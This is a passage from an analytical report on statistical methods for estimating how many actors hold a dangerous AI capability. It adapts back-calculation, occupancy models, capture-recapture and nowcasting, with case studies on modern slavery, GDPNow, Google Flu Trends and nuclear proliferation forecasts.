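$$E[Y(t)] = \sum_{s \le t} A(s)\, f(t-s).$$

The analyst observes $Y$, takes $f$ from other evidence, and looks for the series $A$ that best explains the events.

The number of recent acquisitions is the hardest to estimate. Suppose that 5% of holders have their first visible event in the quarter of acquisition, 15% one quarter later, 30% two quarters later and 50% three quarters later. With ten acquisitions in each of four quarters, the expected number of first events in the fourth quarter is 10. If acquisitions had jumped to 40 in the fourth quarter, the expected number would be 11.5. A count of about 10 typically varies by around 3 by chance, so the analyst could not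 tell a fourfold jump from no change. The same jump in the first quarter would have raised the expected fourth-quarter count to 25, which is easy to detect. Even 58 acquisitions in the latest quarter would have a 5% chance of producing no visible events in that quarter.

Estimates also depend heavily on $f$. *Models for the HIV infection and AIDS epidemic in the United States* (1989) put the number of infected Americans in April 1987 at about 563,000 to 1,110,000, before adjusting for unreported AIDS cases. In a co-written comment on a later back-calculation study, Gelman agreed that the results were sensitive to the assumed incubation times and criticised the study for not judging which times were plausible. He also preferred the name "backprojection", which sounds less like an exact calculation.

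Extra information collected at diagnosis helps estimate how long ago a person was infected. *Estimating HIV Incidence, Time to Diagnosis, and the Undiagnosed HIV Epidemic* (2015) added patients' counts of CD4 cells. These immune cells become scarcer as an untreated infection progresses, so a low count points to an old infection. A forensic report on a cyberattack might similarly help date when the attackers acquired a capability. If they used a model released in June, they can't have held that model before June, although they may have had the same capability through another model.

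HIV researchers could measure incubation times in patients whose infection dates were roughly known, and most untreated infections eventually led to AIDS. Nobody has comparable data on the time from acquiring an AI capability to a first detected misuse, and many holders will never misuse it. If only one holder in ten ever causes a visible event, an analyst who assumes that all of them do will underestimate the total by a factor of ten. For now, back-calculation is probably more useful for ruling out histories of the capability's spread that don't fit the misuse reports than for estimating the number of holders.

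### Repeated searches of a fixed list

When the possible holders can be listed in advance, an analyst can check each one several times for signs of the capability. Ecologists survey ponds this way because a visitor may hear nothing at a pond where a given species of frog or toad lives. *Estimating Site Occupancy Rates When Detection Probabilities Are Less Than One* (MacKenzie, Nichols and colleagues, 2002) presents an *occupancy model* that jointly estimates the share of wetland sites where the species lives and the probability of detecting it there.

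Say an analyst searches three times for evidence on each of 40 organisations, and finds 14 holders at least once. If each search detects half of the holders, the probability that all three miss a given holder is $0.5^3 = 0.125$, so the 14 are 87.5% of an estimated total of 16. If each search detects only a fifth, that probability is $0.8^3 = 0.512$, and the estimated total is 29.

The number of repeat detections indicates which of these is closer. These are the patterns to expect:

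| Share of holders each search detects | Found once | Found twice | Found three times | Never found | All holders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One half | 6 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 16 |
| One fifth | 11 | 3 | 0 | 15 | 29 |

If searches keep turning up the same names, they are probably missing few holders. If nearly every find is new, many holders probably remain. The model makes this exact by giving each search record a probability. Let $\psi$ be the share of candidates that are holders and $p$ the detection probability. A candidate found only in the second search has probability $\psi(1-p)\,p\,(1-p)$. A candidate never found is either a missed holder or no holder at all, so its probability is

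$$\psi(1-p)^3 + (1-\psi).$$

Multiplying these terms over all 40 candidates gives the probability of the whole record, and the analyst picks the $\psi$ and $p$ that make it largest.

Volunteers heard American toads at 10 of 29 sites (34%), and MacKenzie and colleagues estimated that the toads lived at 49%, with a standard error of about 13 percentage points. Volunteers heard spring peepers, which are easier to detect, at 83% of the sites, and the corrected estimate was 85%.

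The estimates become unstable when detection is poor. With 11 of the 14 holders found once and 3 found twice, the best fit is about 30 holders. If one more had been found twice, the estimate would be 25, and if one fewer had, it would reach the ceiling of 40, meaning that every candidate is a holder. MacKenzie and colleagues warn against trusting an estimate near that ceiling when $p$ is below 0.15 and there are fewer than seven searches. In their simulations, such estimates were poor even though their calculated standard errors were very small. Results were reasonably unbiased with five searches if each detected at least 30% of occupied sites, and with two searches if each detected at least 50%.

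The model also assumes that no candidate becomes or stops being a holder between searches, that the searches are independent, and that there are no false alarms. The analyst can deal with the first assumption by doing all the searches within a few weeks, and can track changes by repeating the whole exercise each quarter, much as MacKenzie and colleagues propose for changes between breeding seasons. Independence is harder to achieve. Three analysts who read the same news reports will find the same 14 names, and the estimated number of missed holders will be zero even if the reports omit some.

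Holders also differ in how easy they are to find, which can change the estimate considerably. Suppose the searches find eight holders once, four twice and two three times. A single detection probability of 42% gives a total of about 17. But the same counts also fit a total of about 19, with 18 holders that each search detects a third of the time and one or two that it always detects. They fit a total of about 33 equally well, with 25 holders that each search detects a tenth of the time and seven or eight that it detects 64% of the time. Royle (2006), in *Site occupancy models with heterogeneous detection probabilities*, built on earlier work by Link on population counts to show that this problem is general. The data may not distinguish between several descriptions of how detection varies, even when these imply very different totals. Where the differences follow something observable, such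 as whether a developer publishes its test scores, the analyst can let $p$ depend on it. Where they don't, the analyst has to use judgement to choose between the descriptions.

False alarms push the estimate up, and more searching can make the count worse. If 24 of the 40 candidates are not holders and each search wrongly flags a non-holder 5% of the time, three searches produce 3.4 false holders on average, and ten searches produce nearly ten. Royle and Link (2006), in *Generalized Site Occupancy Models Allowing for False Positive and False Negative Errors*, simulated sites of which 60% were occupied. With five visits to each site and a false detection rate of 5% to 10%, the ordinary model estimated occupancy at about 69% to 82%. When they allowed for false detections in real data on the common yellowthroat, a North American songbird, the estimate fell from 72% to 36%.

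Royle and Link's model adds the false-alarm rate as another unknown, so two different occupancy rates can fit the data equally well. Suppose 80% of sites are occupied, and detections occur 70% of the time at occupied sites and 40% of the time at empty ones. The data would look the same if 20% were occupied and the two detection rates were swapped. They resolve this by assuming that detections are more common at occupied sites. This is reasonable for birds and usually for AI developers, but it could fail if companies that lack a capability claim to have it while those that have it keep quiet.

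### Counts without names

An analyst who has repeated counts but cannot tell whether the same actors are behind them, as with monthly totals of anonymous attacks, can use an *N-mixture model* to try to estimate both the number of actors and the detection probability. An average of ten a month could mean 20 holders with a 50% chance of detection or 100 with a 10% chance. With $N$ holders and detection probability $p$, the monthly count has variance $Np(1-p)$, which is 5 for the 20 holders and 9 for the 100. For a given average, a steadier count therefore points to fewer holders and better detection.

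But many other things make counts vary. Suppose the detection probability for the 20 holders averages 50% but varies from month to month with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The variance of the count rises to 8.8, and an analyst who ignores this variation in detection probability infers a detection probability of 12% and 83 holders.

Link, Schofield and colleagues (2018), in *On the robustness of N‐mixture models*, examined this kind of error along with double counting and unnoticed changes in population size. Small violations of the models' assumptions caused large biases, and the usual checks of model fit were unlikely to detect the violations. Barker, Schofield and colleagues (2018), in *On the reliability of N‐mixture models for count data*, advise anyone who needs absolute numbers to collect separate evidence on detection, though simpler models suffice for relative changes.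 The number of holders therefore can't be estimated from changes in incident statistics alone.

### Overlapping lists

If the records do have names, two incomplete lists are enough for an estimate of the total. Let list A name 20 holders and list B name 15, with 10 names on both. List B contains half of list A. If it also contains half of all holders, its 15 names imply a total of

$$\hat N = \frac{20 \times 15}{10} = 30.$$

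The two lists together contain 25 different holders, so the estimate adds five that appear on neither. Ecologists call the method *capture-recapture* because they mark the animals in a first catch and look for marks in a second. Its extension to more than two lists is called *multiple systems estimation*.

The calculation assumes that being on list A makes an actor neither more nor less likely to be on list B. The *odds ratio* measures departures from this. It is the odds of being on list B for actors on list A, divided by the same odds for actors not on list A. Ten holders are on both lists, ten only on A and five only on B. If $u$ holders are on neither, the odds are 10 to 10 for actors on A and 5 to $u$ for the others, so

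$$\text{odds ratio} = \frac{10/10}{5/u} = \frac{u}{5}.$$

If the two lists are independent, the odds ratio is 1, so $u = 5$ and the total is 30. If the odds ratio is 4, then $u = 20$ and the total is 45. The analyst cannot calculate the odds ratio from the two lists because it depends on $u$, the number they are trying to estimate.

For AI capabilities, the odds ratio is probably well above 1, because some actors are much more conspicuous than others. Suppose the holders are 20 famous companies, each with an 80% chance of appearing on any given list, and 100 secretive groups, each with a 5% chance. Within each kind, the lists are independent. Each list has 21 names on average and about 13 are on both, so the formula gives about 34 holders, although there are 120.

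Matching errors usually have the opposite effect. Security companies often give the same hacking group different names, so analysts can miss matches between lists. If they miss two of the ten matches, the overlap drops to eight and the estimate rises from 30 to 37.5. When lists hardly overlap, a single match can change the estimate greatly. Lists of 20 and 15 names imply 300 holders if they have one name in common and 150 if they have two. If they have none, the formula is undefined. *Multiple Systems Estimation for Modern Slavery* studies how much estimates from lists with little overlap change when analysts omit or merge lists.

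A third list gives some evidence about the dependence between lists A and B. Suppose list C has 15 names, of which 6 are on both A and B, 3 on A but not B, 2 on B but not A, and 4 on neither. Because the analyst can see all four groups within list C, they can calculate the odds ratio between A and B there, which is $(6 \times 4)/(3 \times 2) = 4$. Outside list C, 4 names are on both A and B, 7 only on A and 3 only on B. The analyst can now assume that the odds ratio is the same outside list C, which is a weaker assumption than independence between A and B. On that assumption, 21 holders are on no list and the total is 50. If the odds ratio outside list C is 1, the total is 34, and if it is 10, the total is 82.

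### The dispute over modern slavery in the UK

The best-known recent dispute about such estimates concerns victims of human trafficking. British authorities knew of 2,744 potential victims in 2013. Silverman (2014), in *Modern Slavery*, sorted them into five lists by who had reported them: local authorities, non-governmental organisations, police forces (with the National Crime Agency), other government bodies, and the public. He estimated a total of 11,304, with a 95% interval from 9,918 to 13,046. The UK government published this as 10,000 to 13,000 victims in the strategy that led to the Modern Slavery Act 2015.

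In Silverman's table, 2,523 of the 2,744 people, or 92%, were on only one list, so his estimate of some 8,500 unknown victims depended on the 221 people who were on two or more. His model allowed for dependence between pairs of lists. Starting from independence, he repeatedly added the pair that most improved a standard score for fit and simplicity. After dropping one very uncertain term, he had six of the ten possible pairs. For instance, people known to local authorities were more likely to be known to the police, while those the public reported were less likely to be known to most agencies. Silverman called the findings tentative and noted that the assumptions could not easily be verified. Leaving out the public's list changed the result only slightly.

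Whitehead, Jackson and colleagues (2019), in *On the Unreliability of Multiple Systems Estimation*, objected to setting many of the model's dependence terms to "no effect" by assumption and to keeping others only if they are statistically significant. They tested the procedure on simulated data with known properties. Even when the assumed absences were correct, selecting by significance made the estimates look much more reliable than they were. When the assumptions were wrong, the procedure was "totally unsound". They concluded that the method is not suitable for counting potential victims of modern slavery. Vincent, Bales and colleagues (2020) replied in defence of the method in *Misunderstandings of Multiple Systems Estimation*.

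Silverman conceded part of the point in his own re-examination, *Multiple Systems Analysis for the quantification of Modern Slavery* (2019). He found that a small proportion of the possible models gave rather different answers, and that other ways of choosing a model might select one of them. He proposed a Bayesian approach, which was stable on the four data sets he tried.

Binette and Steorts (2021), in *On the Reliability of Multiple Systems Estimation*, tested the estimates on subsets of the data whose true size is known. For example, one can treat everyone on the police list as the whole population and try to estimate its size from the other lists. An estimator that fails this test deserves little trust, but passing doesn't guarantee an accurate estimate of how many people are on no list.

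Despite the dispute, researchers who later reviewed the options for the UK wrote in Policing Insight that overlapping lists were still among the best methods, along with carefully designed surveys. They found that the 2014 figure had followed standard principles most closely, but called for a new estimate because the legal definition had since widened. The critics still seem right about the interval, because the range of 10,000 to 13,000 reflects only chance variation within one chosen model, not the possibility that the model is wrong.

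### The assumption that no list can test

Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield (2021), in *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation*, explain why this kind of dispute is so hard to settle. Let $n$ be the number of individuals on at least one list, and $\pi_0$ the probability that an individual is on none. Then

$$N \approx \frac{n}{1-\pi_0}.$$

The data show how many of the $n$ listed individuals are only on A, how many are on both A and B, and so on, but they contain no information about $\pi_0$. With 25 listed holders, $\pi_0 = 0$ gives a total of 25, $\pi_0 = 0.5$ gives 50 and $\pi_0 = 0.9$ gives 250, and all three are compatible with the same pattern of overlap. To get an estimate, the analyst has to supply a rule that turns the observed pattern into a value of $\pi_0$, which the paper calls the *identifying assumption*. Two examples of such a rule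 are independence of two lists and an equal odds ratio inside and outside list C.

Since the rule concerns people whom nobody has recorded, we cannot test it against the records. Two models can fit the listed individuals equally well and still give arbitrarily different totals. A good fit, or agreement among several models that share the same rule, is therefore no evidence that the total is right. Adding lists that reach new people makes $\pi_0$ smaller, but we still need a rule, and it becomes harder to judge. With four lists, the standard assumption of "no highest-order interaction" means that certain ratios of odds ratios are equal, and hardly anyone has an intuition about whether that is true of refugees or hackers.

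The paper's example is the number of civilians killed in the Kosovo war between March and June 1999. Four lists name 4,400 victims. Three came from interviews with refugees and the fourth from exhumations. An earlier study had used the standard four-list assumption. Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues preferred to assume that two of the interview lists, by the American Bar Association and Human Rights Watch, were independent of each other, since the two organisations covered similar areas and had made no open effort to include or avoid each other's witnesses. They then tried odds ratios above 1 between those two lists:

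| Assumption | Estimated deaths | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| The two interview lists are independent | 9,691 | 8,074 to 11,308 |
| Odds ratio of 1.25 between them | 11,588 | 9,568 to 13,607 |
| Odds ratio of about 1.4 between them | 12,942 | 10,636 to 15,249 |
| No highest-order interaction among the four lists | 16,941 | 5,304 to 28,579 |

A modest dependence, with an odds ratio of about 1.4, raises the estimate by a third, well above the interval calculated under independence. The analysis shows how to use such estimates honestly, by stating the rule, justifying it, and repeating the calculation across the odds ratios that someone who knows the sources finds plausible. Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues say that nobody should publish an estimate from those data if no rule is defensible.

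### Laboratories and open-ended groups

The occupancy model is the natural choice for counting developers of the most capable models, because few organisations have the money, chips and staff to train one. An analyst can list perhaps 40 candidates and search for each repeatedly in test results, job advertisements, purchases and patents. The total cannot exceed the number of candidates on the list. The correction for reporting delays can then add acquisitions from the last few months, for which most evidence has yet to arrive. The main risk is that the list omits a candidate, such as a military programme under an unfamiliar name, because further searches on the other 40 would not reveal it.

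Nobody can write such a list for the groups that run copies of an open-weight model. Overlapping lists work better there because they don't require a register of candidates. The lists might be accounts that AI companies have banned, attackers named by security firms, and police cases. All three record misuse, so the estimate would cover groups with some chance of being caught misusing a model and leave out those that hold the capability but never use it. The lists are also likely to be dependent, since companies and police share information.

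In the example with 20 and 15 names, an analyst who considers odds ratios from 1 to 4 plausible should report 30 to 45 holders, plus a margin for chance. An analyst who cannot defend any range of odds ratios should report only the confirmed minimum of 25.

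## Tests against later figures: real-time estimates of GDP and epidemics

Nobody can check an estimate of how many actors hold an AI capability, because the true number never becomes known. Economists and epidemiologists can check their estimates of this quarter's economic growth or this week's hospital admissions against better figures that arrive weeks or months later. Their track records show how well filters and delay corrections work in practice, and how they go wrong.

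### GDPNow, 2011 to 2025

GDPNow is a model run by the Atlanta branch of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. It estimates how fast US GDP, the value of everything the economy produces, is growing in the current quarter. The estimate is meant to match the first official figure from the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA). Growth is stated at an annual rate, which is how much GDP would grow if the quarter's pace lasted a year.

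The model starts forecasting about 90 days before the official figure is published and updates six or seven times a month. It splits GDP into 13 components and forecasts each one from the monthly data that the BEA will use. Some of these data track their component very closely. For most spending on business buildings, monthly construction data and the GDP component had a correlation of 0.97 between 1985 and mid-2025, according to slides by the model's developer, Higgins (2025), in *Forecasting Challenges in Turbulent Times*. A factor model estimates any monthly data that are not out yet. Nobody adjusts the result by hand, and the code stays fixed until the official figure is out.

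The Atlanta Fed's *GDPNow* page reports that the last estimate before each GDP release missed by an average of 0.77 percentage points over the 56 quarters from mid-2011 to mid-2025. The root-mean-square error, which gives big misses more weight, was 1.17 points. If the errors followed a bell curve, an average miss of 0.77 would go with a root-mean-square error of about 0.96, so GDPNow had more very large misses than a bell curve would produce. A 95% interval would be ±1.9 points if built from the average miss and ±2.3 if built from the root-mean-square error.

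The pandemic accounts for much of this. *An Evaluation of GDP Nowcasts during the Pandemic* (Higgins and McTier, 2022) puts the average miss at about 0.5 points in the five and a half years before the pandemic and 1.9 points from then until early 2022. The average miss of professional forecasters surveyed by the Wall Street Journal rose from about 0.5 to 1.7 points, so human judgement hardly helped. Accuracy has since recovered only partly. *Challenges in Forecasting GDP Growth Last Quarter and This Quarter* (Higgins, 2025) reports an average miss of 0.65 points from 2021 to early 2025, against 0.51 before the pandemic. Estimates made 20 days ahead since 2021 have been about as accurate as those made 80 days ahead before the pandemic.

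Since 2021, the last estimate of a quarter's GDP has been slightly worse than the estimate made 20 days before the release, even though it uses the most data. The forecasts of consumer spending, inventories and trade improved over those 20 days, but their errors no longer happened to cancel out. Higgins and McTier had found the same kind of luck in 2021, when two totals were fairly accurate despite large errors in the components. A good total is therefore weak evidence that the model behind it is right, especially if there are only a few totals to check.

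### Why the New York Fed suspended its model

The New York Fed's Staff Nowcast has the same target but uses a single factor model with about 35 data series. The bank launched it in April 2016 and stopped publishing it in September 2021, citing uncertainty around the pandemic and "the consequent volatility in the data" (quoted in investingLive's *New York Fed suspends GDP Nowcast model*, 2021).

*The New York Fed Staff Nowcast 2.0* by Almuzara, Baker and colleagues (2023) describes the repairs. The new model lets the variance of shocks change over time, so a run of large errors widens the normal range. It also allows one-off outliers of two to five times the usual size, much like the jump model for a sudden open-weight release. A separate "COVID factor", active only from March to September 2020, keeps that period from distorting the relations estimated from other years. The model also has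 a slowly changing growth trend, uses data since 1985 instead of the latest 15 years, and reports intervals. The bank relaunched the nowcast in September 2023.

To test the new model, Almuzara and colleagues reran it over past quarters, each time with only the data that were available on the date in question. These are the root-mean-square errors against the first official figure, in percentage points:

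| Time before the official figure | 2006Q2 to 2019Q4 (55 quarters) | 2020Q4 to 2023Q1 (10 quarters) |
|---|---|---|
| Two months | 1.5 | 2.8 |
| One month | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| One day | 1.1 | 2.8 |

Before the pandemic, the estimates improved as data came in, and the new model did about as well as the old one. Afterwards, even excluding the two most volatile quarters of 2020, the errors were roughly two to two and a half times as large, and two months of extra data did not reduce them. The test is also somewhat generous, because it used the data available at the time but a model designed in 2023. In the spring of 2020, nobody could have known that a COVID factor should switch off in September.

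Guessing the average growth rate of 3.0% for each of those ten quarters would also have given an error of 2.8 points, although a forecaster would not have known that average in advance. *New York FED Staff Nowcasts and Reality* (Siliverstovs, 2021) found something similar for the original model, whose estimates were no better than the historical average while the economy was expanding. In recessions, the model's squared error was about 90% lower than that of the historical average, which makes its typical error about two-thirds smaller.

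This is fairly encouraging for anyone counting holders, because the count matters most when it is changing fast. But even in recessions the model could be badly wrong for a few weeks. In the rerun for the second quarter of 2020, the April employment figures pushed the estimate down to −143.1%, although an economy cannot shrink by more than 100%. By the end the estimate was −36.6%, compared with a first official figure of −32.9%.

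### Intervals that were too narrow

The new Staff Nowcast comes with 50% and 68% intervals, which should contain the outcome in 50% and 68% of quarters. Almuzara and colleagues do not report how often the intervals did so, but they give some widths. At the end of the second quarter of 2020, the 68% interval was 2.8 points wide, or about 1.4 either way, and the estimate was off by 3.7. At the end of the next quarter, the interval was 2.7 points wide and the estimate was off by 8.2. In the calmer third quarter of 2009, it was 2.6 points wide and the estimate was off by 1.0, so the outcome was probably inside the interval.

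If the intervals had stayed at 1.4 points either way for the ten quarters after the autumn of 2020, they would have contained only four of the ten outcomes, while a 68% interval should contain six or seven. They would have had to be twice as wide to contain seven. One would expect a filter to produce narrow intervals at the worst moments if its variance depends more on the model than on its recent errors. The changing variances in the new model are meant to correct this, but in 2020 they did not widen the intervals nearly enough.

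Disagreement between forecasters gives some warning of larger errors. Higgins measures it by comparing the ten highest and ten lowest forecasts in a monthly survey of professional forecasters. Based on past surveys, the disagreement in May 2025 implied that GDPNow's estimate 80 days ahead would be 0.92 points less accurate than it would be with the average disagreement of 2014 to 2019. But the official figure can fall outside the range of the models' estimates. In early September 2025, the Atlanta Fed's model estimated third-quarter growth at 3.1% and a St. Louis Fed model estimated it at 0.57%, as GlobeSt's *Competing Fed Bank Models Show Wide Gap in Growth Forecasts* (2025) reported. Both were too low, since the first official figure was 4.3%, according to NDTV Profit's *US GDP Grows 4.3% In Third Quarter, Fastest In Two Years*.

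### Gold bars and drift in an indicator

GDPNow's largest miss since 2020 came from *drift*, a change in the relation between an indicator and its target, not from volatile data as such. In the notation used for several indicators of one hidden factor, an indicator's offset or loading changes while the model keeps using the old value.

The indicator was imports, which the calculation subtracts from total spending because GDP measures domestic production. In the winter of 2024–25, traders shipped large amounts of gold to the United States. *The Switch* (Higgins, 2025) shows that imports of gold bars rose from $2.1 billion in November to $28.7 billion in January. The BEA leaves most gold bought as an investment out of GDP, but the bars appear in the monthly trade data, and the model subtracted them like any other import. Its growth estimate for the first quarter fell from +2.3% to −1.5% in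 the week to 28 February 2025, according to the Atlanta Fed's *GDPNow and the Gold Factor* (2025).

Higgins admits he had trouble spotting the gold at first. The main trade report listed the bars under "finished metal shapes", and the earlier advance report grouped them with all other industrial supplies. Swiss export data showed the shipments sooner, but the Atlanta Fed chose not to use that data because it does not come from a US government source. From 6 March the Atlanta Fed published a second version that removed gold, partly by ignoring industrial supplies in the advance report. This version replaced the original when the next quarter's estimates began.

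The final estimates for the first quarter were −2.7% from the original model and −1.5% from the version without gold. The official figure was −0.3%, so removing gold halved the error from 2.4 points to 1.2. The New York Fed model's estimate was too high, at about 2.6% in mid-April, as Economist Writing Every Day's *GDPNow* (2025) noted.

Most of the remaining error came from inventories, where a second relationship that GDPNow relied on had broken down. Imported goods that nobody has bought yet should show up in companies' inventories, which count towards GDP. Both versions of GDPNow forecast that inventories would add 0.30 points to growth, but they added 2.25. The BEA had adjusted its inventory figure upward because medicine imports had surged without a matching rise in the Census Bureau's inventory data. Until March 2025 the two agencies' figures for the wholesalers concerned had been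 almost identical, so GDPNow used Census data to predict the BEA's revisions. This method produced errors until late June, when GDPNow corrected its figure for first-quarter inventories by about 1.1 points of growth.

More trade data would not have fixed either problem, and a filter could not have detected from the trade figures alone that the new imports were gold. People found the fault because the estimate looked wrong next to other forecasts and somebody knew what the statistics included. A similar fault might arise for AI if automated systems started downloading an open-weight model's files repeatedly, which would raise the download count without adding any holders.

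### Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends is a more persistent case of drift. Google launched it in 2008 to estimate the share of US doctor visits that were for flu-like illness. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published that share with a delay of about two weeks. Google estimated the current week's share from search terms whose popularity had followed the CDC figures in the past.

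In *The Parable of Google Flu*, Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues (2014) compared Google Flu Trends' estimates with the CDC's figures. From August 2011, the estimates were too high in 100 of 108 weeks. They were more than 50% too high in the 2011–12 season and more than double the CDC figure in February 2013. Chance errors would be too low about as often as too high, so this pattern suggests a fault in the relation the model had learned between searches and flu.

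The fault came from how Google had chosen the search terms. It searched 50 million candidates for the ones that best matched 1,152 data points. With so many candidates, some terms unrelated to flu will match by chance or because, like high-school basketball, they are popular in winter. The model then missed the 2009 flu pandemic, which began outside the usual season. Google revised the model, and the long run of overestimates came afterwards.

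Lazer and colleagues suspect that Google's own changes to its search engine were part of the reason. Google began suggesting related searches and showing possible diagnoses to people who typed in symptoms, which probably increased searches about flu. Suppose 1,000 searches used to go with 100 patients. If the new suggestions lead the same 100 patients to make 2,000 searches, the old ratio gives an estimate of 200 patients. News coverage can also inflate the estimate by prompting healthy people to search.

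The simplest alternative, projecting the CDC's own figures forward from two weeks earlier, had an average error about a third lower than that of Google Flu Trends. Combining the two sources cut the error by about half, so the searches were informative once a slower, more reliable series corrected their level. The errors were also predictable, because an overestimate one week usually meant another the next. An analyst could have removed much of the bias by comparing each estimate with the CDC figure that came out two weeks later. But all of these remedies need the CDC figures. Without them, Google Flu Trends would have shown a plausible wave of illness every winter, and nobody could have known that it was twice as high as the real one.

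### COVID-19 hospitalisations in Germany

In Germany, the real-time estimates were of an official count that was itself slow to complete. During the pandemic, the authorities tied restrictions to the number of COVID-19 patients admitted to hospital per 100,000 people over seven days. They assigned each patient to the day when the health office registered the infection, even if the patient went to hospital two weeks later. The figure for any given day therefore kept growing for weeks or months, and the figures for the latest days were always too low.

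*Collaborative nowcasting of COVID-19 hospitalization incidences in Germany* (Wolffram, Abbott and colleagues, 2023) compared eight methods from independent teams, following a plan registered in advance. Every day from 22 November 2021 to 29 April 2022, the teams estimated hospitalization incidence for that day and the 28 days before it, for the whole country, each state and each age group. These 159 days of estimates amount to far fewer than 159 separate tests, because neighbouring days share most of their data. Broadly, the methods scaled up recent counts with the same kind of delay correction as in the example of AI acquisitions.

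The corrections removed much of the bias. The remaining bias was mostly downward, because most teams underestimated how many patients are reported after very long delays. Almost all the methods also gave intervals that were too narrow, so the final figure fell outside them more often than it should have.

These two faults are connected. Suppose the final count will be 10,000, and 5% of the patients are added after the longest delay that a team allows for. The team's estimate will then be near 9,500. If random variation gives a 95% interval of 4% either way, the interval runs from 9,120 to 9,880 and excludes the final count. Estimates of how many actors hold a dangerous AI capability would have this problem to a much greater degree, because some holders are never detected.

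For the most recent days, which matter most, the average of all the submitted estimates was more accurate than any individual method. On average over all 29 days, the most accurate method was a single model that allowed for longer delays than the others and also used the number of new infections, an indicator that is available earlier than hospital admissions. Averaging the estimates reduces errors that differ between teams, but does little about an error that most of them share, such as cutting off the delays too early.

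### The final figure also moves

Even in these fields, researchers do not learn the exact values. The BEA revises its first GDP figure twice in the following two months and again in later years. For late 2008, during the financial crisis, the earlier version of the New York model estimated GDP growth at −3.6%, very close to the first official figure. The New York Fed's *Just Released* (2019) reports that later revisions put the fall at more than 8%. Both the model's estimate and the first official figure had therefore understated the depth of the recession.

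Even less dramatic revisions are often as large as the models' errors. The BEA raised its growth figure for the second quarter of 2026 from 1.5% to 2.2%, according to Financial Express' *US economy grows 2.2% in Q2, up sharply from earlier 1.5% estimate*. It raised the third-quarter figure from 3.4% to 4.3%, according to Khaleej Times' *US economy roars ahead in third quarter, inflation remains high in October* (2026). The third-quarter revision, 0.9 points, is larger than GDPNow's average error. Before the pandemic, the final error of Almuzara and colleagues' model was 1.1 points against the first official figure and 1.4 against the third.

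Measured accuracy depends on which figure is used as the truth. An AI tracker that is scored on how well it predicts next month's published list of capable models could score very well even if the list leaves out most of the actors that hold the capability.

### What AI capability tracking lacks

The largest difference is that no agency will ever publish a final figure for, say, the number of actors that could break into a corporate network with AI in September 2026. When the US government shutdown of autumn 2025 made the BEA cancel its first estimate of third-quarter GDP, the figure still came out in December, about eight weeks late. An analyst counting actors would have no way to check the remaining error in an estimate, as GDP forecasters could on 30 April 2025, when the official figure showed how much error was left after the gold adjustment.

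The delays are also less stable in AI. GDPNow's developers publish a calendar of data releases for most of the year ahead. CAISI's assessments of two successive Z.ai models took about three and five weeks. Two cases are too few to establish a pattern, and a developer or agency can change its publication policy at any time. Reports of misuse depend on when an attacker makes a mistake and whether the victim discloses the attack.

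An analyst cannot easily reconstruct what was known on a past date. The Atlanta Fed keeps its GDP estimates back to 2011 in a public spreadsheet, and the New York Fed archives each estimate when the official figure appears. Without such records, people tend to test a method on data that were corrected later, which makes the method look more accurate than it was. Google never published the full list of search terms behind its flu estimates, so outsiders could not properly repeat the work. Anyone tracking AI capabilities would need to save dated copies of test results, download counts, incident reports and their own estimates from the start.

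Even if a true count of holders came out every quarter, checking the intervals would take years. Suppose an analyst's 95% intervals contain the truth only 80% of the time. Over 20 quarters, they would still have a 7% chance of missing at most once, and one miss is the expected number for accurate 95% intervals. Detecting even this large a fault with any confidence would therefore take about five years.

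Analysts can check some parts of the count sooner. They can predict how many developers will have a model that completes The Last Ones by a given date, archive the prediction, and score it when the test results are out. This would test estimates of the developers, $D$, and perhaps of some customers with access through a service. It would provide almost no evidence about $C$, the holders that run somebody else's model in private. A relation between indicators and holders that works for companies with published test results may well fail for groups that publish nothing, and analysts would have no later figures with which to detect the failure.

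## Case histories: counting nuclear programmes, spyware customers and AI misusers

Inspections, declassified files and sellers' own statements have revealed some of the facts about secret weapons programmes and spyware sales over the years. Researchers can use these facts to check earlier counts of actors that had good reason to hide, although there is no official figure a month later, as there is for GDP.

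### Kennedy's forecast and the analysts' record

In March 1963 four countries had nuclear weapons: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France. Kennedy (1963), in *The President's News Conference*, said he was haunted by the feeling that there might be ten by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975. There were six in 1970, because China had tested a bomb in 1964 and Israel had secretly built its first weapons by 1967. The count for 1975 is six or seven, depending on whether exploding a device is enough to count. India exploded a nuclear device in May 1974 but called it peaceful, and it decided to build an arsenal only in 1989, according to *Separating isotope facts from fallacies*, a study of American, British and West German intelligence.

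The forecast for 1975 was too high by a factor of two or three, but Kennedy was arguing for a ban on nuclear tests and describing what might happen "unless we are successful". In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning all but underground tests, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty followed in 1968. These policies may have kept the number low, or the forecast may have been too high from the start. There is some evidence for the second explanation. In June 1963, before either treaty, US intelligence agencies concluded that nuclear weapons would not spread widely over the next ten years (Burr 2012, *Declassified 1964 National Intelligence Estimate Predicts India's Bomb But Not Israel's*).

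The same agencies had been more pessimistic in 1957. The National Security Archive's *National Intelligence Estimates of the Nuclear Proliferation Problem* (2005) includes their first estimate on the subject, in which they were almost certain that a growing number of countries would get the bomb within a decade. The number did double, from three to six. But the analysts had also thought that Sweden would probably build a bomb and that Japan had an even chance of doing so, and neither country did.

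Miller (2021) scored close to 200 US assessments, made between 1957 and 1966, of whether particular countries were seeking nuclear weapons or would do so. Almost 80% were correct, but the early ones were often wrong. The *Online Appendix for "Learning to Predict Proliferation"*, which accompanies his article, reports that 39% were correct in 1957, 56% in 1958 and 92% in 1960.

The early analysts were also much too confident. In 1957 and 1958 they judged it certain 14 times that a country was seeking or would seek the bomb, and were right six times. From 1960 to 1966, 29 of 31 such judgements were right. Judgements given a 75% chance of being true proved right 35% of the time in the first period and 76% in the second. The assessments are far from independent because the same countries come up repeatedly, with West Germany and Japan accounting for 20 each. Another 54 assessments used words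 such as "could" or "might" and were too vague to score.

Miller thinks the analysts improved because they learned from their early failures. After the 1958 estimate, the board that vetted estimates complained about thin sources, and the State Department asked embassies for more reporting. The Corona spy satellites, which the United States introduced in 1959, are a less convincing explanation because they were not aimed at the European allies and Japan, where the estimates improved, and a photograph of an Indian reactor could not show what India's government would decide. *Separating isotope facts from fallacies* also finds that more information about intentions did not by itself make assessments more accurate.

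### Overestimates and missed decisions

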